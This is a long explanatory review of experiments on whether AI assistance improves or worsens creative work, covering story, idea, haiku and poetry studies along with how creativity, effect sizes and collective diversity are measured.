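# Does AI assistance improve or reduce the quality of creative work? What co-creation studies found and why they disagree

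## What co-creation studies compare and how they score creative work

In human–AI co-creation, a person and an AI system both contribute to one creative work, such as a poem, a short story or a list of product ideas. The AI system is usually a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to reply to instructions, called prompts. In experiments, some researchers have found that people make better work with the model than without it, some have found that they make worse work, and some have found that individual works improve but different people's works become more alike.

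In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. About a third wrote alone. The rest could ask GPT-4 for three-sentence story ideas, with one group limited to one idea and the other to five. Readers rated the assisted stories higher, but those stories were also more similar to one another. This mixed result rests on choices about what counts as creative, who scores it, whom to compare the assisted writers with, and how to measure similarity. Other teams have made these choices differently.

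### New and valuable

Most psychologists use what they call the standard definition, that a creative product is both new and valuable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) explains that novelty isn't enough, because a meaningless string of letters can be new. But a creative product doesn't have to be new in all of history. Newton's calculus, for example, was creative even if Leibniz developed it first.

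Philosophers argue more about whether creative work must be valuable. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird imagine an elaborate torture device that kills its victims too quickly to torture them. They think it may be creative even though it is no good even as a torture device. Experimenters mostly keep the value condition and have to decide what the work should be good for. Doshi and Hauser used a rather commercial standard, scoring a story's "usefulness" by whether it suited its audience, could grow into a whole book and was likely to be taken on by a publisher.

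Whether AI help appears to improve a story can also depend on how its originality and value scores are combined. If the help changes a story's scores from 0.9 for originality and 0.3 for value to 0.6 and 0.5, the average of the two falls from 0.60 to 0.55, but their product rises from 0.27 to 0.30.

Kim and Runco (2026), in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, object to adding the two scores because one quality can then make up for the absence of the other. An aeroplane built of cinder blocks, for example, would earn a decent score for originality alone. They also object to multiplying the scores, because a work that scores 0.5 on both gets only 0.25. They propose the geometric mean, the square root of the product, which gives that work 0.5 but still gives zero when either quality is missing. Doshi and Hauser avoided the problem by reporting novelty and usefulness separately.

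### Outside raters

The scores usually come from raters who took no part in making the works. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, 600 people read six stories each and gave their first ratings before being told which writers had used AI. Using several raters per work matters because some people rate more harshly than others. In *Two-Player Alternate Uses Test*, Hemmatian, Keshmirian and colleagues (2026) collected about six ratings on a five-point scale for each of some 1,900 ideas, and used a statistical model to estimate and correct for each rater's severity.

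The best-known procedure is the Consensual Assessment Technique, devised by the psychologist Teresa Amabile. According to *A Decision Tree Based Methodology for Evaluating Creativity in Engineering Design*, judges with experience in the field work independently, take the works in random order, and rate them against each other rather than against a fixed standard. Amabile also recommends rating several dimensions, such as technique and aesthetic appeal. *Random Forest Predicts Human Ratings of Creative Stories* reports that researchers still treat the method as a gold standard. One weakness, noted in *Divergent semantic integration (DSI)*, is that the judges never state their criteria, so a high score doesn't show why a work earned it. Expert time is also expensive.

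### Computed measures

Partly to save that labour, researchers have looked for creativity measures that a computer can score. Many start from the alternate uses task, in which people list unusual uses for an everyday object. For a brick, "doorstop" is a common answer and "passive thermal battery" an original one. Researchers count the answers (fluency) and the kinds of use (flexibility), and score originality by how rare an answer is among all participants' answers. Some also score the amount of detail. Rarity depends on who else took the test and when. *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity* (Olson, Nahas and colleagues, 2021) reports that using a paper clip to change the card in a smartphone, once an unusual answer, had become one of the most common.

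Computers get round this by measuring distance in meaning. A program turns each word or text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words people use in similar contexts. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose "cat" is (0.8, 0.6, 0), "dog" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "thimble" is (0, 0.6, 0.8). Each list is a vector of length one, so multiplying two lists number by number and adding the products gives their similarity. This is 0.96 for cat and dog, and 0.36 for cat and thimble. The cosine distance is one minus the similarity, or 0.04 and 0.64.

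The divergent association task, which Olson and colleagues introduced, applies this directly. People name ten nouns as different from each other as possible. The program takes the first seven valid ones, averages the distances between all 21 pairs and multiplies by 100. The three-word example above would score 40. In real use, a list of body parts (arm, eyes, feet, hand and so on) scored 50, and "hippo, jumper, machinery, prickle, tickets, tomato, violin" scored 95. Most people score between 65 and 90.

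This task scores a person's creativity rather than the quality of a particular work. Doshi and Hauser gave it to their writers beforehand to see who gained most from the AI's ideas. The score is only a rough guide to a person's creativity. In Olson and colleagues' unscreened samples, it correlated at about 0.3 with originality on the alternate uses task. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, add that creativity involves choosing and refining ideas as well as coming up with varied ones.

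Researchers can use the same distance measure to score finished answers by how far each one lies from the prompt or from other people's answers. In a test with single-word associations, *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis* reports near-perfect correlations between distance and people's ratings of novelty, but only moderate ones with their ratings of creativity. Longer texts are harder to score. Older methods ignore word order, so they can't tell using a pen to "break a record" from using it to "record a break", an example from Olson and colleagues. Newer embeddings take context into account, but Huang, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, still advise against trusting a single distance score for a story. They also warn that embeddings built mainly from English text may mistake cultural difference for low or high originality.

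### Compared with whom

The most common comparison is with a solo baseline, in which a person does the same task without AI. Doshi and Hauser randomly assigned different people to each group. Hemmatian and colleagues had each of their 62 students work under every condition. This removes differences between people but lets practice affect the results, so half the students took the solo test first and half took it last.

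Comparing people who work with AI to people who work alone can't separate the effect of an AI partner from the effect of having any partner, so Hemmatian and colleagues also paired students with each other. Students spent four minutes thinking up uses for an object with another student, four minutes with GPT-4, and four minutes reading a ready-made list of ideas. Ideas from the GPT-4 sessions scored 0.11 points lower for originality than ideas from the human pairs, which the researchers treat as no difference. The pilot was small, and they call their estimates exploratory.

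The AI alone is often the hardest baseline to beat. *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* (2026) compares 1,212 solutions to three open-ended tasks. A single AI outscored pairs of people on two of the tasks and tied on the third, and pairs of AIs outscored them on all three. That comparison included no teams of a person and an AI, so it doesn't measure the effect of AI assistance.

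Invented scores on a ten-point scale show how much hangs on this choice.

| Who made the work | Average score | Assisted person's lead |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 5.0 | +1.0 |
| Two people together | 6.2 | −0.2 |
| The AI alone | 6.6 | −0.6 |
| A person with the AI | 6.0 | |

These numbers support both the claim that AI helps people create and the claim that people make the AI's work worse. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call it augmentation when the team beats the person, and synergy only when the team beats both the person and the AI. They describe a real case from outside creative work that shows the same pattern. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and people who saw the AI's prediction with 69%.

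The right baseline depends on the decision. A novelist deciding whether to use a chatbot would compare co-created work with what people write alone, while a company deciding whether it still needs a copywriter would compare it with what the AI writes alone.

### Effect size

Studies use different scales, so a one-point gain in one isn't directly comparable to a one-point gain in another. Percentages don't solve this because they depend on where the scale starts. A rise from 5 to 6 on a scale that starts at 1 is a 20% gain. If the same scale started at 0, the rise would be from 4 to 5, a 25% gain. Researchers usually compare studies by effect size, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of the scores.

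Take the invented solo and assisted averages of 5.0 and 6.0, and suppose 40 people in each group. The spread (standard deviation) is 1.9 among the solo works and 2.1 among the assisted ones. Gallardo‐Gómez, Richardson and Dwan (2024), in *Standardized mean differences in meta‐analysis*, give the formula for pooling the two:

pooled spread = √[(39 × 1.9² + 39 × 2.1²) / 78] = √4.01 ≈ 2.0

effect size = (6.0 − 5.0) / 2.0 = 0.5

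This is Cohen's d. Hedges' g reduces d slightly to correct for small samples, by about 1% with 40 people per group and about 4% with ten. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.5 means the average assisted work scores higher than roughly 69% of the solo works.

By a common rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large, but some methodologists reject these labels because what matters depends on the setting. Effect sizes can also mislead because they depend on how much scores vary. Suppose a second team recruits only students from one writing course, and their scores have a smaller standard deviation of 1.25. The same one-point gain would then give an effect size of 0.8.

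Effect sizes let researchers pool many experiments in a meta-analysis, as Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) did for 28 studies of creative tasks in *Generative AI and Creativity*. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments of all kinds, published between 2020 and mid-2023, and found that whether teams of people and AI did better depended on the baseline. The teams scored 0.64 above people alone but 0.23 below whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. Only 34 of the 370 effect sizes came from tasks in which people created something. On those tasks, the teams scored 0.19 above the better of the two, but there were too few cases to rule out a difference of zero. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzes the same studies and argues that they underrate the teams, because few of the experiments gave people the feedback they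 would need to learn when to trust the AI.

### How alike the works are

Each score so far rates a single work or a single person, so none of them measures whether different people's works resemble each other. Collective diversity measures this across a set of works. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, compute it by subtracting the similarity of each pair of works from 1 and averaging the results. They get the similarity from embeddings; it is 1 for identical texts and approaches 0 as the texts become less alike.

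Diversity here is one minus the average similarity between pairs of stories. If three people write stories alone and the three pairs have similarities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the diversity is 0.5. If three others write with an AI and the similarities are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the diversity is 0.2. Researchers call this drop homogenisation, and it would be just as large if raters preferred every assisted story.

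Doshi and Hauser used a slightly different measure, comparing each story with the average embedding of the other stories in its group. When writers could get one AI idea, similarity rose by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale. The stories that people wrote alone spanned only about 8 points, so the increase equals about a tenth of that range.

Most experiments compare a group in which nobody can use the AI with a group in which everybody can. Outside the laboratory some people use it and some don't. Nguyen and colleagues therefore write diversity as a function of *x*, the share of people who use the AI:

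diversity = (1 − *x*)² × (solo diversity) + *x*² × (assisted diversity) + 2*x*(1 − *x*) × (average dissimilarity between a solo and an assisted work)

In the example, two solo stories differ by 0.5 on average and two assisted stories by 0.2. If a solo and an assisted story also differ by 0.5 on average, diversity is 0.425 when half the people use the AI and 0.2 when everyone does, so the first half of the adopters cause only a quarter of the loss. If a solo and an assisted story differ by 0.7 instead, diversity at half adoption is 0.525, slightly higher than with no AI. An experiment in which either nobody or everybody uses the AI measures the loss only at full adoption.

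### General-purpose models and optimised aids

Studies also differ in the AI tool they use. A general-purpose model is a language model, such as ChatGPT, that people use as released. Haase and colleagues tested 14 of these at their default settings and found that the same model, given the same prompt, could produce anything from below-average to original answers. Rewording the prompt also affected some models differently from others. Huang and colleagues conclude that creative output depends on the model and the prompt together. A finding about GPT-4 is therefore specific to the instructions it was given, and GPT-4 is far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

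An optimised creativity aid is a tool adapted to a creative task. One way to adapt it is to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of a particular kind of text, such as published short stories, or on people's preferences between texts. Fine-tuning can also reward the model for giving varied answers. The other way is to keep the model as it is and adjust how people use it, through prompts that ask for dissimilar ideas, settings that make less likely words come up more often, or a workflow in which the AI suggests ideas and the person does all the drafting.

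The line between open chat and a designed workflow is not always clear. Doshi and Hauser's writers could only request short story ideas from GPT-4, not chat with it, which is already a designed workflow. Hemmatian and colleagues told GPT-4 to offer one idea per turn in a single sentence, and they filtered out any reply that shared more than half its words or word-pieces with an earlier message. They did this to make the model a fair match for a human partner, not to get more creative ideas from it.

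## The view that AI assistance improves creative work

People who argue that AI assistance improves creative work often point to the difficulty of finding a first idea alone. A weak idea can spoil a well-written story, and a language model can offer several ideas in seconds. Doshi and Hauser describe such ideas as a "springboard" from which a writer can branch off into different storylines, and add that a ready starting point may help someone with writer's block.

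The argument also implies that less creative writers should gain most. Huang and colleagues, who reviewed research up to June 2026, report that in most independent comparisons language models outscored the average person on tests of divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many varied ideas, by about 0.5 to 2.6 in Hedges' g. The most creative people still outscored the models in some of the comparisons. Suppose an AI's story ideas typically rate 6 out of 10. A writer whose own ideas rate 4 gains two points by borrowing one, while a writer whose ideas rate 8 can ignore the AI and lose nothing. The average rises and the gap between them narrows, provided each can tell which idea is better.

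This view holds that people with an AI make better work than similar people make alone, as judged by outside raters. It doesn't require that the person and the AI together beat the AI working by itself, that the person becomes more creative in any lasting way, or that the best writers improve. It concerns single works, so it could be true even if everyone's stories grew more alike. Doshi and Hauser hold this limited view. They found a gain for individual writers and warned in the same article about a loss of variety across the group.

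### Eight-sentence stories with ideas from GPT-4

Doshi and Hauser recruited their 293 writers in the UK through Prolific, a website that finds participants for studies, and did not select them for writing experience. Each writer got one of three topics at random: an adventure on the open seas, in the jungle or on another planet. Writers in the two assisted groups could press a button that sent GPT-4 a fixed request for a three-sentence plot on their topic. They could read the reply but not copy and paste it.

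Of the 100 writers who could get one AI idea, 82 asked for it. Of the 98 who could get up to five, 93 asked for at least one, and the average across all 98 was 2.55. Doshi and Hauser counted everyone in an assisted group as assisted, even if they never asked for an idea. This keeps the comparison fair, because people who choose to use an AI may differ from those who don't.

The 600 evaluators, also ordinary Prolific users, rated the stories on nine-point scales, and between 9 and 14 of them read each story.

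| Gain over solo writers | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty, all writers | +0.21 points (5.4%) | +0.31 points (8.1%) |
| Usefulness, all writers | +0.19 points (3.7%) | +0.45 points (9.0%) |
| Novelty, less creative writers | 6.3% | 10.7% |
| Usefulness, less creative writers | 5.5% | 11.5% |

Judging by the percentages, solo stories averaged about 3.8 for novelty and 5.0 for usefulness. Stories by writers offered five ideas averaged a little over 4 for novelty, still below the middle of the scale. Evaluators also found these stories better written, more enjoyable, less boring and more likely to have a plot twist than solo stories, but not funnier.

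The less creative writers are those who had scored low on the divergent association task, which asks people to name ten unrelated nouns. With five AI ideas available, evaluators' ratings of their stories rose by up to 26.6% for how well written they were and up to 22.6% for how enjoyable they were. That brought them level with the high scorers, whose stories were already good and who gained almost nothing. Both groups had asked for ideas equally often, so the low scorers' larger gains didn't come from using the AI more. These results fit the argument, although the test is only a rough guide to creativity.

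Doshi and Hauser's results are harder to reconcile with the rest of the argument. If writers gain by picking the better idea, they should have some sense of what is good. But writers with access to AI rated their own stories no higher than solo writers did, and Doshi and Hauser say that people in the experiment generally judged their own work inaccurately. Perhaps choosing among someone else's ideas is easier than judging one's own finished story. Or perhaps GPT-4's typical idea was better than most people's, so even writers who chose poorly benefited. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and it didn't measure whether any writer was stuck before seeing the AI's ideas.

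Better evidence that AI helps at the idea stage comes from design work. *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* divides creative work into coming up with ideas and carrying them out, and reports a laboratory experiment in which AI greatly raised creativity at the idea stage. It proposes that the effect at each stage depends on the person's expertise, partly because experts can become fixed on the solutions they know. If so, AI might help skilled designers break from habit as well as give beginners somewhere to start, which Doshi and Hauser's results alone wouldn't suggest.

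The gains in the story experiment came with a rise in similarity, equal to 10.7% of the range of the solo stories' scores in the one-idea group and 8.9% in the five-idea group. It is easy to misread the first figure as meaning that assisted stories were 10.7% more alike, when the rise was under one point in a hundred. (It also happens to equal the novelty gain for less creative writers, which has nothing to do with it.)

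The writers stayed close to the AI's ideas. Solo stories averaged 82.85 in similarity to a randomly chosen GPT-4 idea on the same topic. Stories in the one-idea group scored 4.29 points higher in similarity to the ideas their writers had seen. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using the AI but the stories as a whole become less varied.

### What eight sentences can show

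The obvious objection to this experiment is that the stories were short. A three-sentence summary supplies most of the plot of an eight-sentence story, but a novelist who borrowed one would still have to invent nearly everything, including the characters and scenes. Doshi and Hauser accept that the effect might weaken in longer stories if the ideas no longer guide the writer enough.

Another objection is that the writers couldn't direct the AI. They could choose whether to ask for an idea, but they couldn't say what kind they wanted, reject part of it or ask for a change. Doshi and Hauser argue that their results are therefore probably a lower bound, since writers with full control could get more suitable help. That's plausible, but control could also reduce the benefit. The writers had to compose their own sentences because they couldn't paste the AI's. In an open chat, they could ask for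 a whole story and hand it in, and the result would depend on how good GPT-4's stories were. The study tested the effect of borrowing ideas, which may differ from the effect of borrowing text.

Doshi and Hauser say they did not study professional writers or unusually creative people, and they found no sign that the AI's ideas pushed the best stories beyond what creative people managed alone. The experiment is weak evidence that AI would help a published novelist, but it is more relevant to a teenager with a homework assignment or someone who has to write a children's story for a company newsletter.

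The experiment also had no group that got ideas from a source other than GPT-4. The solo writers used only their own ideas, so the results can't show whether a list of story prompts from a library book would have helped just as much.

### Gifts, toys and dining tables

Experiments with a web-search group can partly answer that last question. In *An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity*, Lee and Chung (2024) asked people to solve everyday and commercial problems, such as choosing a creative gift for a teenager, making a toy or finding a new use for things around the house. Some used ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), some used a search engine such as Google, and others had no help, though not all five experiments included all three groups.

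Two sets of judges then scored the ideas without knowing how people had produced them. According to Rice University's *ChatGPT could help people with creativity in everyday tasks, study says*, one set came from the same population as the participants, and the other consisted of experts with more than five years of relevant business experience. Both preferred the ChatGPT ideas. Rice Business' *AI Is Providing a Fresh Perspective to Everyday Problems* reports that the judges considered originality and practicality, and that ideas made with ChatGPT scored 15% higher on average than those made by traditional methods. The ChatGPT ideas also scored higher in tasks that called for empathy, where Lee and Chung say people had expected ChatGPT to do badly.

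Lee and Chung credit ChatGPT with combining distant concepts into something coherent. A search engine also gives people material to start from, but they have to combine it themselves, so having somewhere to look explains only part of the gain.

Lee and Chung also found that ChatGPT was good at ideas that were "incrementally new rather than radically new", meaning ideas that improve on something that already exists instead of breaking with the established pattern. When they asked for a dining table that nobody sells, the ChatGPT group suggested a rotating table, a floating table and a table that adjusts its height to suit the meal. Judges rated this group's ideas the most creative, but each of these three is a dining table with one feature changed.

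Lee and Chung think this happens because the model recombines concepts from its training data. Huang and colleagues give a related explanation: training rewards a language model for predicting the most likely next word, and the most likely answer is rarely the most novel. This matters little for a birthday present, but more for a company that wants an unfamiliar product. Chung told Rice Business that humans "still hold the upper hand" in disruptive innovation, a judgement based on GPT-3.5, which is an early and weak model by the standards of late 2026.

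Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*, reran the analysis on the original data and reproduced the results. They found two small coding errors and a typographical error, none of which substantively changed the findings. They list effect sizes from 0.32 to 1.88. If scores follow a bell curve, the average ChatGPT idea scored higher than about 63% of the comparison ideas at the low end and about 97% at the high end.

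The most serious doubt about the experiments is whether they measured collaboration. Lee and Chung found that judges rated ChatGPT's ideas about equally creative whether or not people had modified them. Prochazka and colleagues then checked data from one experiment, using the time each person spent as a stand-in for effort, and found that time and creativity were unrelated among ChatGPT users (a correlation of −0.079). Time is a crude measure of effort, since people may spend it reading or doing something unrelated. But if people's changes made no difference, the experiments mainly show that ChatGPT had better ideas than the participants. That still supports the view that AI assistance improves creative work, because people can submit ChatGPT's better ideas as they are, but it is weak evidence about collaboration.

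Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reanalysed the same data and found that ideas from ChatGPT users were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 comparisons, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Meincke and colleagues don't dispute that the individual ideas were better.

### A person who only chose the poems

If people add so little to the AI's ideas, they may not need to write anything at all. Jimpei Hitsuwari and three colleagues at Kyoto University came close to testing this with haiku. Their article, *Does human–AI collaboration lead to more creative art?* (2023), compares poems by human poets, poems by an AI and what the researchers call human-in-the-loop poems.

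The AI was AI Issa-kun, a haiku generator from Hokkaido University named after the poet Kobayashi Issa. The human poems came from a *saijiki*, an almanac of seasonal words with example verses. Kyoto University's press release on the study, *人間とAI のコラボレーションは、より創造的なアートにつながる* (2022), explains how the researchers made the other two groups. For the human-in-the-loop group, they used AI haiku rated highly by three people who took no further part in the experiment. For the AI-only group, they drew AI haiku at random. The three people therefore only selected poems and did not write or edit any.

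In the experiment reported in Jiji Press' *AIとの共作、プロ上回る 俳句評価で実験* (2022), 385 readers each rated the beauty of 40 of the 80 haiku out of seven. The chosen AI poems averaged 4.56, compared with 4.15 for the poets' and 4.14 for the random AI poems. Readers couldn't tell which poems came from an AI, but they gave lower beauty ratings to the ones they guessed were AI-made.

Choosing can produce a gain of this size quite easily. Suppose the AI's poems vary in quality with a standard deviation of one point, and the choosers' ratings correlate at 0.5 with those of the readers. Throwing away the worse half of the poems would leave a set that averages 0.8 standard deviations higher in the choosers' eyes. Only half of that advantage carries over to the readers, so the average in their eyes rises by

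0.8 × 0.5 × 1 point = 0.4 points

The actual difference between chosen and random AI poems was 0.42. The example uses invented numbers, but it shows that three people with moderately good taste could produce the whole result by choosing among poems, without improving a line. Selection may also explain the result in Doshi and Hauser's five-idea group, where writers could look at several plots before settling on one.

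Choosing is part of making, so the selection of the AI haiku isn't a fair reason to dismiss the result. Photographers take hundreds of frames and keep one. The poets' haiku had also been selected, for publication in an almanac, so the chosen AI poems beat published work rather than a random sample of human verse.

A better objection is that amateurs picked poems that other amateurs liked. Jiji Press reports that the choosers had at most four years' experience of writing haiku, and the press release calls them and most of the 385 readers amateurs. Experienced poets might have picked different poems or preferred the published poets' work, and the researchers say that experts may read haiku quite differently. The experiment also lacked the solo baseline that matters to a beginner, because it compared the amateurs' selections with published poets' work and not with haiku the amateurs had written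 alone.

### The task that comes next

All these experiments end when the person hands in the work, but Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues (2025) looked at what happened afterwards. In four experiments, they gave more than 3,500 people ordinary office tasks, such as writing a Facebook post, drafting an email, brainstorming, or reviewing a subordinate's performance. According to Fortune (2025), some people used ChatGPT for the first task and then did a second without it, while others did both unaided.

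The assisted work was better in the ways the researchers measured. Their own account, reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership as *Research: Gen AI Makes People More Productive—and Less Motivated*, reports that assisted performance reviews were longer, more analytical and more helpful in tone, and that assisted emails were warmer and more encouraging. A good manager might want all of these qualities, but they are measures of polish and tone, not evidence that the writing was more original. The experiments therefore support the view more for competent everyday writing than for poems or stories.

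When people moved on to the unaided task, their intrinsic motivation (interest in the work for its own sake) fell by 11% on average and their boredom rose by 20%. Both stayed fairly steady among people who had worked alone throughout. Wu and colleagues think the AI had taken over the demanding parts of the first task, which are often the parts that make work absorbing. People felt less in control while using the AI, and when they went back to working alone they regained their sense of control but not their enjoyment.

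This is consistent with the claim that assistance improves the task at hand, but an estimate of the benefit over a working day should also include the effect on the next task. A copywriter who writes one slogan with ChatGPT may be bored when starting the next one alone. Wu and colleagues recommend that people use AI output as a starting point to refine, and that managers follow assisted tasks with work that leaves people in charge. The 11% and 20% are averages from short online experiments, so they don't show whether the boredom fades or grows over months of use.

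### Newer models

These results all come from old models. AI Issa-kun predates ChatGPT, Lee and Chung used GPT-3.5, and Doshi and Hauser used GPT-4 when it was new. Newer models may help more, since they should supply better starting points. In the haiku experiment, AI poems that nobody had chosen tied with the poets'. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), readers who knew nothing about the authors gave AI-written poems an average of 5.30 out of seven and human-written ones 4.18. That comparison covered just ten poems, and the haiku experiment had different readers and a different kind of poem, so the two results don't show a clear trend.

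But a stronger AI also leaves the person with less to add. Lee and Chung's participants already seem to have added little to GPT-3.5's ideas, and in the haiku experiment three people contributed only their taste. Doshi and Hauser's most creative writers gained nothing from GPT-4's plots because they could already match them. A model with better plots than theirs might help them too, but they would then be in the position of the weaker writers in 2024, whose stories improved because the ideas weren't their own.

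## The view that AI assistance makes creative work worse

People who think AI assistance makes creative work worse argue that reading a finished draft shapes what a writer writes next, even when the writer is free to discard it. They therefore doubt the assumption, made in the argument for assistance, that a writer with better ideas than the AI can ignore it and lose nothing.

McGuire, De Cremer and Van de Cruys (2024), in *Establishing the importance of co-creation and self-efficacy in creative collaboration*, set out this argument and tested it on poetry. They expect some of the harm to come from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to what one saw first. A person who starts from an AI's poem about the sea will probably submit the same poem with some words changed. Starting from a draft also means the person only has to correct a poem instead of deciding what it is about, and correcting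 requires little exploration. They also think that editing lowers creative self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can produce creative work, because the AI has already chosen the direction. People who doubt their own ideas then try fewer of them.

Anchoring hurts only when the AI's draft is worse than what the person would have written, because being pulled towards a better one helps. Lost confidence could hurt even when the draft is good, if the person accepts it without looking for something better.

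### Editing an AI's poem

McGuire and colleagues asked people on Prolific to write an eight-line poem in two stanzas, with no time limit. They analysed 96 people after removing those who failed an attention check. Half wrote alone. The other half first received a complete AI-generated poem, with instructions that they could leave it as it was, make small changes, or delete it and start from scratch.

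The software made editing easy. People could retype any line or choose a replacement from a menu. When they changed one of the opening lines, the menus further down offered lines that rhymed with the new version.

The AI was a recurrent neural network, an older kind of language model, rather than a chatbot like ChatGPT. It had learned from 500 million words of ordinary web text with no poetry in it. For each line it generated 2,048 candidates and kept the one that did best on rhyme, syllable count, likely wording and fit with a theme. The system set the theme by drawing three words at random, such as "goddess, ritual, shrine". McGuire and colleagues used their own software because companies keep changing public chatbots and researchers have little control over what participants do in them.

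Ten professional poets then each scored all 96 poems, plus 50 that the AI had written by itself, for creativity from 1 to 40. They didn't know who had written any of them. The solo poems averaged 18.23, the edited poems 12.55 and the AI's own poems 9.45. The gap between solo and edited poems is about 1.2 standard deviations, so the average solo poem scored higher than roughly 89% of the edited ones.

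The editors improved the AI's poems by about three points on average. But they were free to delete the drafts, and if they had all done so, they should have scored about as well as the solo writers. Instead, having a draft lowered their scores by nearly six points. They seem to have had some sense of this, since they rated their own poems 19.13 on average, while the solo writers rated theirs 23.88.

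### Taking turns with the AI

McGuire and colleagues then recruited 152 new people to test whether a different way of working with the same AI would remove the harm. As before, one group wrote alone and another edited a complete AI poem. A third group took turns with the AI. They chose a set of three theme words from a list of 100 and wrote the first line, then the AI wrote the second, and they alternated until the eighth. They could change any line at any stage, including the AI's. Ten other poets scored the results.

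| How people wrote | Poets' score, editing experiment (1–40) | Poets' score, turn-taking experiment (1–40) | Creative self-efficacy, turn-taking experiment (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 18.23 | 15.74 | 4.71 |
| Taking turns with the AI | | 14.70 | 4.62 |
| Editing the AI's poem | 12.55 | 12.53 | 3.74 |
| (AI alone) | 9.45 | | |

McGuire and colleagues conclude that the deficit disappears when people co-create. The turn-takers scored significantly higher than the editors, by 2.17 points, an effect size of a little under 0.5. They scored about one point lower than the solo writers, which was not a statistically significant difference. But with some 50 people in each group, the experiment can't measure a gap of that size precisely. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from one point in the turn-takers' favour to three points against them, and three points is nearly as much as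 the editors lost. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that taking turns does less harm than editing, but weaker evidence that it does no harm. Nothing in it suggests that the AI helped anyone write a better poem than they would have written alone.

The editors' averages are almost the same in both experiments, but they aren't directly comparable because the poets rated poems relative to one another. In the editing experiment, the 50 weak AI poems may have raised the scores of the good ones. The effect size for editing was about 1.2 in that experiment and about 0.7 in the turn-taking experiment, which had no AI-only poems, so the smaller figure may be the better guide.

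It is also unclear which feature of the new interface helped. The turn-takers chose their theme, set the direction with the first line and wrote half the poem themselves. They may have benefited from regaining the planning stage, which *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* treats as the main source of novelty, or from writing more of the poem.

### Confidence as the explanation

McGuire and colleagues think the turn-takers did better because they felt more capable. They measured this feeling, called creative self-efficacy, by asking people how much they agreed with three statements, such as "I was good at coming up with ideas for the poem". The turn-takers felt about as capable as the solo writers, and the editors felt less capable. The researchers used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the difference between the poems this difference in confidence could explain.

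The method splits an effect into a part that passes through some intermediate variable and a remainder. Taking turns instead of editing raised self-efficacy by 4.62 − 3.74 = 0.88 points. The analysis also estimates how much higher the poets' scores were for each extra point of self-efficacy, among people who used the same interface. Multiplying these two numbers gives the indirect effect. McGuire and colleagues report an indirect effect of 0.78 points, so the second number must have been about 0.89:

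0.88 × 0.89 ≈ 0.78

The total gap between turn-takers and editors was 2.17 points. On this estimate, confidence accounts for 0.78 of those points, a little over a third, and the other 1.39 came about in some other way. To measure the uncertainty in the 0.78, McGuire and colleagues randomly resampled their data 10,000 times and repeated the calculation each time. The resulting 95% interval runs from 0.16 to 1.68, which excludes zero but leaves open whether confidence explains very little of the gap or most of it.

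The bigger uncertainty is whether confidence improved the poems. McGuire and colleagues assigned the interfaces at random, so the interface did change both people's confidence and their poems, but they didn't assign confidence at random. The sample statement is in the past tense, and people who have just written a good poem have good reason to agree that they were good at coming up with ideas for it. If taking turns helped only because people could pick a theme they liked, the turn-takers would still write better poems, notice this and report more confidence, and the analysis would still produce a positive indirect effect through confidence. Talent could also distort the result, because better poets probably feel surer of themselves. A direct test would change only people's confidence, for example by praising a random half of the writers before they all used the same interface.

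This problem is worse in surveys. Hwang and Wu (2025), in *The influence of generative artificial intelligence on creative cognition of design students*, surveyed 121 students in southern China. Those who scored higher on a scale of AI knowledge and perception also reported more self-efficacy and better creative thinking. A mediation analysis attributed part of the link between AI scores and creative thinking to self-efficacy, which suggests that AI builds confidence, whereas McGuire and colleagues found that editing lowers it. But Hwang and Wu did not assign students to use AI, and confident students may take to it more readily.

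### Stories written in two stages

If the harm comes from an early AI draft, bringing the AI in later should help. *Sequential Human-AI Collaboration Impairs Narrative Creativity in University Students* reports a 2026 randomised trial in which 112 students wrote a story in two stages. Some worked without AI, and the others used a generative AI system that contributed before the student (AI-first), after the student (AI-follow) or alongside the student (AI-parallel). Ten trained raters and an AI scoring model judged the stories, and the analysis adjusted for initial differences between the students.

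Students in the AI-first and AI-follow groups wrote significantly less creative stories than students working alone. Those in the AI-parallel group did no better than the solo writers. None of the arrangements raised creative self-efficacy.

Anchoring doesn't easily explain the AI-follow result, because those students didn't begin from an AI draft. Perhaps the problem is that one party finishes its stage before the other begins, so neither can respond to the other as the story develops. In McGuire and colleagues' experiment, participants who took turns handed over after every line and lost little. This explanation fits both experiments, but neither tested it.

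If the students were divided evenly, each group had 28 people. A trial with groups of that size can reliably detect only large differences, of roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation or more. It could therefore have missed a moderate benefit or harm from the AI-parallel arrangement. Small trials also tend to exaggerate the effects they do detect, because a modest loss reaches statistical significance only when chance makes it look bigger.

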